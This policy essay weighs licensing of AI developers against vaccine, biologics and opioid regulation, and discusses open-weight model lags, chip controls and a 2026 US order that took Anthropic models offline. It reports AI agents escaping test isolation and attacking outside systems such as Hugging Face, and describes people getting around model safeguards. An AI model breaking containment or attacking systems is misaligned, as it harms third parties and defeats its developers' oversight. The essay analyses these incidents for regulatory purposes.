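Suppose two companies each make 100 batches and use the one-liter test. Thirty of the first company's batches are contaminated to this degree, but only one of the second company's is. On average, the first company catches 19 bad batches and sells the other 11, so about 14% of the batches it sells contain live virus. For the second company, the figure is about 0.4%.

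Every batch that either company sells has passed the same test, so a regulator needs more than those results to tell the companies apart. Seeing the first company's 19 failures would be enough. In this case the company's record is much better evidence about a batch than the batch's own test result.

### The Cutter incident

On April 12, 1955, researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine worked. The same day, after a few hours of discussion, the government licensed five companies to make it. Salk made the vaccine by growing poliovirus and killing it with formaldehyde. Within two weeks, doctors were reporting paralysis in children who had received vaccine from one of the five companies, Cutter Laboratories of California. Some of Cutter's batches contained live virus. By the usual estimate, they caused about 40,000 mostly mild cases of polio, paralyzed about 200 people and killed ten.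 Some victims had never been vaccinated and caught the virus from someone who had.

Cutter was an established maker of biologics, and the vaccine it sold had passed the required tests. Even with hindsight, a jury found in 1958 that the company had not been negligent, although it had to pay damages because the vaccine was unfit for its purpose. Later investigators linked some other cases to vaccine from Wyeth, another of the five. Licensing had failed to exclude a company with a dangerous product.

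Cutter had found live virus in some batches during production and thrown them away, but the rules didn't require it to tell the government about batches it did not plan to sell. Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had also found live virus in samples of Cutter's vaccine in 1954, and officials licensed the company anyway.

The government had also relaxed the checks on the polio vaccine. In the large trial of 1954, the manufacturer, Salk's laboratory and the government each tested the vaccine, and a manufacturer had to make several safe batches in a row. When the vaccine went on general sale, the government relied mainly on the companies' own tests and no longer required consecutive safe batches.

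Cutter recalled its vaccine on April 27 at the government's request. In May, the government suspended the whole vaccination program while experts reviewed each manufacturer. Investigators thought clumps of material in the vaccine had shielded some of the virus from the formaldehyde. New rules required better filtering and larger test samples. Companies also had to report on every batch, including failures, and show that they could make safe ones consistently. The small government laboratory that oversaw biologics became a separate division with more staff.

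These changes made the tests stronger and let officials see how often a company's process failed. Before 1955, the government had licensed companies based on their conduct without collecting some of the most useful evidence about it.

### How two licenses became one

By the 1990s the FDA had taken over biologics, and a company needed one license for its product and another for the establishment that made it. FDA's *Elimination of Establishment License Application* (1996) ended the separate establishment application for four kinds of product:

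- therapeutic DNA plasmids, which are small rings of DNA
- therapeutic synthetic peptides of up to 40 amino acids
- monoclonal antibodies for use inside the body
- other therapeutic products made with recombinant DNA technology

Scientists could now analyze these products much more rigorously and learn more from testing the finished product. The agency had first proposed to include any "well-characterized" biotechnology product. It listed the categories instead because it couldn't define that term clearly enough for companies to know whether their products qualified.

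Vaccines and blood products stayed under the old system for the time being. Healthy people take vaccines, so safety matters more than usual. Blood can carry infections that a test of the final product may not detect, and the FDA still wanted detailed information about the facilities that handled it.

The agency still regulated factories for the four exempt categories. Companies had to describe their manufacturing methods and follow federal rules on good manufacturing practice, and officials inspected their plants. The exemption mainly reduced paperwork and duplicate licenses. For example, a company that hired a contractor to do part of the manufacturing could now take responsibility for the contractor's plant, which no longer needed its own license. An AI law could similarly make developers responsible for the data centers they rent, instead of licensing those data centers separately as Smith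 suggests.

In October 1999, FDA's *Biological Products Regulated Under Section 351 of the Public Health Service Act* (1999) replaced separate establishment and product licenses with a single license for all biologics, including vaccines and blood. A 1997 law had called for the change, and FDA (1999) expected it to simplify applications and reduce paperwork. The change did not reflect a new ability to judge every vaccine from the finished product alone. Under the regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, approval still means FDA has found that both the establishment and the product meet the requirements.

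So regulators of biologics only partly judged the producer instead of the product. They relied most on the producer's methods where product tests were weakest, but they also used batch tests from the early years. When the tests improved, they stopped requiring a separate license but kept the inspections.

### What AI developers have in common with vaccine makers

Licensing vaccine makers worked as well as it did partly because their methods were stable. Once a company had shown that it could make safe vaccine, it kept using the same process, so its past batches were good evidence about new ones. Changes to a process were dangerous, as Cutter's troubles with large-scale production showed.

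AI developers constantly change their methods to make better models. A company might train five harmless models and then use a new method that makes the sixth behave very differently. Its record would be better evidence about routine work, such as protecting weights or setting up tests, which it can do in much the same way for each model.

Vaccine inspectors also knew most of what they were looking for. They knew that tetanus from a horse could end up in serum and that formaldehyde might not kill all the virus in a vaccine. When they didn't know about a hazard, neither licenses nor tests helped. From 1955 until the early 1960s, some polio vaccine contained a monkey virus called SV40, which came from the kidney cells manufacturers used to grow poliovirus. Researchers discovered it in 1960, after millions of people had received it. They have not established that it harmed them.

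Some hazards of AI development are similarly well known, such as the theft of a model's weights or an agent getting out of a test environment. An inspector can prepare a list of questions about these. Such a list is harder to write for a model that works against its developer in a way no one has seen before.

The third advantage was the batch test. AI developers test their models too, but passing those tests is weaker evidence of safety than passing a batch test. One advantage of AI is that developers can record nearly everything their agents do in training and testing, and search the records again when they learn of a new problem. A vaccine maker can't test doses that people have already received.

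Feedback was also quick when something went wrong. The Cutter victims fell ill within weeks, and investigators could trace their vaccine to a company and a batch. AI developers may get equally quick feedback if one of their agents breaks into another company's computers, provided someone notices and can tell whose agent it was.

### Break-ins before release

In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached outside systems during tests or training. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13. METR investigated the attack and found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in a hacking evaluation had joined in, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI established only on July 20 that its own agents had probably carried it out.

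Anthropic soon disclosed that its models had also breached three organizations, during tests it had set up incorrectly. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions that OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, a claim no court has yet ruled on.

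These incidents are strong evidence against relying only on tests just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a pre-release test could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The harm happened while the company was still finding out what its agents could do. Apollo also points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, for example whether its monitoring covers every place where it uses agents. Apollo does this kind of evaluation for a living, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the dates of the incidents support it.

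Some of a developer's relevant conduct is also fairly easy to judge. An inspector can find out whether a test computer is cut off from the internet, who watches the agents overnight, and how long it takes to shut them all down. If the answers are bad, she could require changes before the next test.

But all four companies would surely have qualified for a license, because they have security teams, large budgets and written safety policies. If a licensing office had existed in January 2026, its approval of these companies would not have helped anyone predict that all four would have an accident that year.

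Licensed companies could still be safer than others, because these four may run far more agents than a small company does. If a large developer had five accidental break-ins in a million hours of agent testing and a small one had one in 10,000 hours, the small developer's rate would be 20 times higher. No one has published comparable figures for real companies.

The number of known incidents also depends on how hard a company looks for them. Suppose developer A has 100 incidents in a year, detects 80 and reports them all, while developer B has 200 but detects and reports only 20. An official who counted reports would license B and refuse A. A regulator therefore has to judge how well a company detects and handles its failures before drawing conclusions from the number reported. It also needs someone outside the company to check how well the company does this.

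### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. These "embedded evaluators" can look at training records, internal tests and how staff respond to problems, as well as the finished model.

Evaluators had already tried something similar briefly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models to assess the risks from agents the companies used themselves. The assessment covered the four weeks ending March 16. The Hugging Face attack came about four months later, which is a reason to have someone there continuously.

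Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on October 15, comes closest to what the companies promised. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

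OpenAI announced its program a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, each with a different task.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | The level of risk, incidents and the company's practices | Anthropic can't veto findings but can remove narrow kinds of information; METR can object publicly |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control during training, tests and internal use | Six people for four months; they can speak only to approved staff without involving OpenAI |
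| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Narrower than the study METR proposed |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December; no published results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

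OpenAI's terms give Transluce far less access than an employee has, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states. OpenAI approves which Transluce staff may take part and decides on any request to see more, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Transluce isn't taking payment, and it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

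Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She thinks interviews matter because employees can tell an evaluator what he has missed. Apollo can't publish what it learns from such conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

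OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI also agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it would look bad, though it can withhold data for security or to protect its intellectual property. An outsider may find it hard to tell why OpenAI withheld something.

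A bigger gap for a licensing office is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as the commentator thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They mostly examine models and tests at an earlier stage than usual, which is useful but closer to inspecting the product than to judging the company. METR's work at Anthropic also covers the company's practices, so it is closer to what a licensing office would need.

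Evaluators might also be too few or too dependent on the company. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of experience behind them, while six people will struggle even to read everything a frontier developer produces. Bank examiners also work for the government, whereas AI companies choose these evaluators themselves.

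Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But Anthropic's evaluators also include the consulting firm Accenture, and the same article reports that the two companies have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Accenture therefore has more to lose than METR does from a report that angers Anthropic, though it may still do careful work.

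As of December 2026, embedded evaluation consisted of voluntary pilots, most of which had only just begun. A licensing law could make it compulsory and let officials choose the evaluators and read the unredacted reports. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. The findings would have more influence if a regulator could suspend the company's license.

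### What evaluators could measure

An evaluator with access to the records could estimate how many incidents a company has missed, using a method similar to one ecologists use to count fish. Suppose the company finds 80 incidents in a year's records, and the evaluator searches the same records independently and finds 50. If 40 of those 50 are already on the company's list, the company seems to be finding about 80% of incidents, so there were probably about 100. If only 10 are on the list, the company seems to be finding about 20%, and the total is probably about 400.

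This assumes that the two searches are independent. If both use the same detection software, they will tend to miss the same incidents, and the true total will be higher than the estimate. But even a rough figure would help with the problem of developers A and B, because it would let a regulator reward a company for finding its failures instead of punishing it for reporting them. It would also have been useful in 1955, when Cutter had records of failed batches that the government lacked.

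It is much harder to establish whether good conduct predicts safer models, because there are so few frontier developers. Suppose inspectors rank four companies by their safety practices in January, and by December the ranking exactly matches the companies' order by serious incidents per hour of testing, from fewest to most. There are 24 ways to order four companies, so a worthless ranking would match exactly about 4% of the time. If one neighboring pair were swapped, a worthless ranking would do at least that well about 17% of the time. A regulator might need years to learn whether its license criteria worked, and developers would have changed their methods by then.

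Regulators could learn faster by comparing projects within a company. For example, a developer could isolate its agents more strictly in half of its test projects, chosen at random, and compare how many escape attempts succeeded in each half. With thousands of test runs, it might have an answer in weeks. If the stricter method worked better, the regulator could then require every licensed developer to use it, much as the 1906 rule required every maker of smallpox vaccine to test for tetanus.

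Experiments like that could show which practices keep agents contained. They would provide much less evidence about whether a model that stays contained will help a stranger build a weapon after its release. On present evidence, a regulator is probably better at judging how well a developer controls its own agents than whether a model is safe, and the accidents of 2026 suggest that judging that control is worthwhile. But no one has shown that a well-run company's models are less dangerous once other people can use them.

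## Can dangerous models be kept inside the approved group?

Rules about developers and users can prevent harm only among the people they reach. A simple formula illustrates how much this matters. Let c be coverage, here the share of all the harm that people within reach of the rules would otherwise cause. Let e be the share of that harm the rules prevent. Then:

remaining risk = 1 − c·e

If coverage (c) is 0.9 and the rules' effectiveness (e) is 0.8, 28% of the original risk remains. If coverage drops to 0.5 and effectiveness stays the same, 60% remains. Even perfectly effective rules would then leave 50%, so a regulator with poor coverage should usually try to improve coverage first.

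A rule can apply to nearly every user and still have poor coverage. If 99% of AI users go through identity checks, but criminals running a downloaded model at home would cause half of the harm, coverage c is only 0.5.

The formula also assumes that criminals give up when a developer refuses them. If a share s of the prevented harm comes back because people switch to a model outside the rules, the remaining risk is 1 − c·e·(1 − s). With c at 0.9, e at 0.8 and s at 0.5, 64% of the risk remains instead of 28%. How many people would switch depends largely on how good the freely available models are.

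### How far open-weight models trail

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. For each day, it took the open-weight model that scored highest on its index of general ability, which combines many tests. It then found the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better, allowing for error in the scores, and counted the days since. Under a stricter rule, which required the open model to score higher, the lag was six months. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of three months.

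AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the hacking abilities of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of older closed models. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On a simulated company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

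CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached similar results with different tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) include newer models in their comparisons.

| Source and date | Ability compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average, or 6 by the stricter rule |
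| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General and hacking | About 6 months in general, 4 in hacking |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

Some of the variation comes from when the lag is measured, because it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. By Raschka's measure, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3.

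These figures may understate the true lag. Epoch AI warns that closed developers don't always release their best models, and that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. But AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to maximize their performance. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, adds that Epoch AI and CAISI test coding in a simple standard setup, without the software that models are trained to use.

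An average lag can also hide the abilities that matter most. AISI said it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By November, one open model had come fairly close to a restricted one. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, describes a test in which the evaluation company Vals had models break into simulated company networks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, available only to approved users, achieved about 81% of the objectives, and an open DeepSeek model achieved 73%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, moving from one company's network into another's, where OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's achieved 21.

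An attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's model. A criminal could therefore make at least five attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with the better model.

### A release that officials saw coming

A government may know what an open-weight model can do before anyone can download it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI began offering Kimi K3 through its servers on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on July 23, found that the model was well behind the leading American ones. It didn't turn any of 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any code, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. But Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step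 attack on a company network, in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

TechInformed reports that Moonshot then released the weights. Moonshot's terms require some companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, but people who run it only for themselves don't need one. A thief could download it without identifying himself.

Neither agency had the power to stop a Chinese company from publishing. Even the American government's voluntary reviews of frontier models for hacking risk reportedly didn't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

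In August, Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.3, announced that it would voluntarily hold back the model's weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards and gave selected security partners access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this delay with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks is enough time to find some flaws, but many owners of affected software won't have installed a fix by then. Stronger safeguards are also a weak substitute for access control, because users of an open model can remove them.

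### How quickly training gets cheaper

Even if developers stopped publishing weights, people outside the approved group could still train their own models. Training gets cheaper as chips improve and as engineers learn to reach the same performance with less computation. Researchers disagree about how fast the second trend, called algorithmic progress, is.

The 44-fold gain in image recognition that Narayanan and Kapoor cited means the computation needed for a given result halved about every 16 months. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it halved every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. They used more than 200 test results from models published between 2012 and 2023. In January 2025, Dario Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would halve the computation needed every six months.

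If chip prices stayed the same, the fall from $150 million to $1 million would take over nine years at the image-recognition rate, a little under five at Ho and colleagues' rate, and about three and a half at Amodei's.

Small groups may benefit less than these figures imply. In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues tested individual innovations on small models and added published results for others. Together, the innovations explained less than a 100-fold gain, while Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the difference to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with the amount of computation. If they are right, a large company gains much more from better methods than a group with a few chips does.

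Some capable models already fall below the legal thresholds. In early 2026, the open-weight Kimi K2.5 had a capability score of 148 in Epoch AI's data, close to the 150 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, which is below both the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and California's of 10²⁶. The figure is about an eleventh of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5. Better methods may not explain all of the difference, since developers can also copy some of what other models have learned.

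Even at the fastest of these rates, it would take years before a small group could train a frontier model, while open-weight models trail the frontier by months. For now, publishing weights reduces coverage sooner than cheaper training does.

### False accounts and leaked models

People can also get into the approved group by lying about who they are. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but in February 2026 it said that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. They were collecting Claude's answers to train their own models, a method called distillation. In one case, a network that resold access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

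That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which an honest programmer might easily reach. Someone examining accounts one at a time could therefore miss a pattern that was obvious across thousands of them. The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and would benefit from restrictions on them.

Distillation may pass on some abilities better than others. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind in hacking. If the model learned from the answers of closed models that refuse to write attacks, those answers would have given it no attacks to imitate.

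Other criminals use real customers' accounts. In January 2025, Microsoft announced a lawsuit against a group that had used stolen credentials to reach its AI services and got around the safeguards. The group then sold access, along with instructions for making harmful images. Checking customers' identities more carefully wouldn't have helped, since the customers were genuine. But Microsoft kept the models on its own servers, so it could cut the group off once it noticed.

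Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group of approved users, but Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a few members of a private online forum had gained access on the day the model was announced, partly through someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating.

A company can't recall leaked weights the way it can close an account. In January 2024, someone posted a compressed copy of a language model made by the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. A vetting process would probably have approved that customer.

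The more organizations hold a copy of a model, the harder it is to prevent a leak. Suppose each one has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is 33% with 40 organizations and more than 99.9% with 1,000. This supports Shevlane's preference for giving approved users a service instead of a copy.

### Painkillers in a closed chain

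American drug law shows how much can leak out of a system in which every supplier has permission. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 requires manufacturers and distributors of opioid painkillers, pharmacies that sell them, and doctors who prescribe them to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The DEA can refuse or revoke a registration, so registration is in effect a license. The agency also limits how much manufacturers may produce each year, and distributors must report their opioid shipments and any suspicious orders.

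Between 2006 and 2012, companies in this system shipped 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills, according to DEA data that The Washington Post obtained through a court case. Many went to patients who needed them, so the total doesn't measure diversion. Some local figures are harder to explain by medical need. One pharmacy in Kermit, a West Virginia town of about 400 people, received nearly nine million hydrocodone pills in two years. In 2010, 98 of the 100 American doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone from their own offices were in Florida, where some clinics sold painkillers to almost anyone who could pay.

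The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counts nearly 280,000 deaths from overdoses involving prescription opioids between 1999 and 2021, though many of the victims had also taken other drugs.

The main weakness was the conduct of registered companies and doctors, along with poor supervision. Distributors made money on every order, so they had little reason to report suspicious ones. McKesson, one of the largest, processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs in Colorado between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 of them as suspicious. The DEA had the shipment records but was often slow to act on them. It also raised the yearly limit on oxycodone production 39-fold between 1993 and 2015.

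The chain of registration also did not include patients, who could sell their pills or give them away. In government surveys, about half of the people who misused painkillers said they got them from a friend or relative.

In terms of the formula, coverage of legally made pills was high, but the rules prevented too little of the harm. Better enforcement helped. After Florida acted against the clinics, its oxycodone overdose death rate fell by about half between 2010 and 2012. But as pills became harder to get, many users across the country turned to heroin and illegally made fentanyl, which never passed through a registered company. People shut out of a restricted AI service could similarly turn to open-weight models.

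The DEA's reports showed how many pills a pharmacy received but not what happened to each one. A developer that logs every request has much better information, but the logs help only if someone examines them and is willing to lose a profitable customer.

### Chips, cloud records and agreements

Governments may be able to control chips better than models, because chips can't be copied like files. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the supply of AI chips is also concentrated. Nvidia dominates their design, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and ASML in the Netherlands is one of a few suppliers of the machines TSMC needs. In 2023, high-end AI chips were fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced, so a rule about them would leave almost all other computing unaffected.

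The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have still brought in large numbers. In 2025, Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated the number smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. O'Gara and colleagues say a frontier developer may use more than 100,000 chips, though the smuggled chips probably went to many buyers. Chinese developers still publish open-weight models that are only months behind the frontier, although the controls may have slowed them.

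Cloud companies' records could help trace misuse of the largest open models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so if each takes up half a byte, it needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, or about 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few criminals own that much equipment, so many would have to rent it or buy access from someone who had it, and the provider could check who they were. Microsoft's case suggests that such records can help a company find who misused a model.

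These records become less useful as smaller models improve. GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion weights, which would take up only about 160 gigabytes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer chips match the frontier within a year. Checks on people who rent computers might therefore add some months to the open-weight lag, but after that many criminals could use their own machines.

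Governments could also require manufacturers to make AI chips that run only with a valid digital license, an approach O'Gara and colleagues call offline licensing. For example, an authority could issue a license for a fixed amount of computation. The chip would check that the license was genuine, count its operations, and stop when it reached the limit. It would need a counter that its owner couldn't turn back. A company that lost its license to train models then couldn't keep using its chips, even in a country that inspectors couldn't visit.

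No country has tested such a system on frontier AI. O'Gara and colleagues consider protection against tampering an unsolved problem, especially if the attacker is a government with physical possession of the chip. Designing and manufacturing new chips would also take time, and existing chips would keep working without licenses.

A simpler restriction, on gaming chips, failed quickly. In February 2021, Nvidia launched a graphics card with a limit on how fast it could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally published software that removed the limit, and by May 2022 a mining company had bypassed the version on later cards. Nvidia presumably spent less on protecting a gaming product than a government would demand for AI, but a state that wanted advanced AI could also spend far more on breaking a restriction than people who only wanted cheaper mining.

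Agreements between countries have worked better for controlling chipmaking machines than for controlling AI models. In 2023, Japan and the Netherlands joined the United States in restricting exports of advanced chipmaking equipment. ASML has never delivered its most advanced type of machine to China, which makes it much harder for Chinese companies to manufacture the best chips. No similar agreement stops anyone from publishing model weights.

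An agreement to limit the publication of weights would need to include China, whose developers make the best open models. By Raschka's measure, the leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier in December. If Chinese developers stopped publishing and American ones continued, the best open model would at first be about six months behind the frontier instead of three. A dangerous ability would stay within the approved group for years only if every country with a capable developer took part.

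### When a few months are enough

Open-weight models have recently roughly matched the ability of closed models within about three to seven months. Access control therefore only delays the misuse of any particular ability. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare, but the delay helps only if they make repairs quickly enough.

The Firefox browser is an encouraging case. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in it, 14 of them serious, and Mozilla sent fixes to hundreds of millions of users, according to Anthropic. Mozilla then got early access to Mythos Preview. In April, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively." Early access only partly explains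 the rise in fixes, since Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits better techniques for directing the models.

A social media post reproduced by Mediafax summarizes a paper on 13 large American companies that received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. They disclosed about 120% more flaws than expected from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology companies, which couldn't get the model. Compared with 26 large companies outside China, the increase was about 40%. Anthropic chose the 13, so they may have differed from the others in ways the comparison missed. The figures also cover flaws disclosed, not flaws repaired on customers' machines.

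A fix protects only the people who install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built working attacks from eight of them. Open models can now do this too. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed flaw reports private for several months to protect people who update late, but Epoch AI's result suggests that the fix itself can reveal enough to build an attack.

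The speed of installation therefore matters a great deal. Suppose defenders have a four-month head start and take two months to find and fix a flaw. If half of the remaining vulnerable computers install the fix every two weeks, about 6% will still be vulnerable when attackers get a similar model. If it takes six months for half to install it, 79% will be. Browsers that update themselves are closer to the two-week rate, and hospitals may be closer to the six-month rate. According to The Next Web, Papadatos, a critic of open releases, argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. After the release of GLM-5.3 Flash, the blogger jyn wrote that Glasswing and Daybreak were running out of time, and that the hard part that remained was installing the fixes.

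People still disagree about how much harm the delay prevented. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. He considered GLM-5.3 comparably capable and saw little public evidence of change more than a month after its release. Critical flaws then surfaced in widely used software, in a wave that some people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In Epoch AI's Firefox example, the victim would still have to visit the attacker's website.

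A large number of disclosed flaws could also mean that defenders are finding them faster, so it doesn't measure how much criminals have done. A better measure would be how often attackers exploited flaws that defenders had already found with restricted models, and how many victims had been offered a fix in time.

A few months would help less against biological weapons, because a vaccine usually takes longer to develop, test and distribute. A government could use the time to require more laboratories to screen DNA orders, but only if it already had the legal power and the laboratories had the equipment. Otherwise the ability might become freely available before the defenses were ready, and licensing could not reverse that.

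## Can licenses be granted by known rules at an acceptable cost?

Published rules let a developer work out in advance what it has to do to get a license. When officials decide case by case, the developer has to guess, and a well-connected company may guess better than a careful one. In June 2026, the US government began deciding who could use two companies' newest models, although it had no licensing law or published criteria.

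### An order that disclaimed licensing

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified method of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They could also work with officials to choose those partners.

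The order states that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license or any other advance permission for releasing a model. The administration had briefly considered licensing the most powerful models, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed the decision not to license them, but warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that classified benchmarks could still turn a voluntary review into gatekeeping that favors established companies.

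### How Fable 5 went offline

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both built on the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release.

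On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat.

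At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring a license before any foreign person could have access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even if that person was in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The threatened penalty was criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

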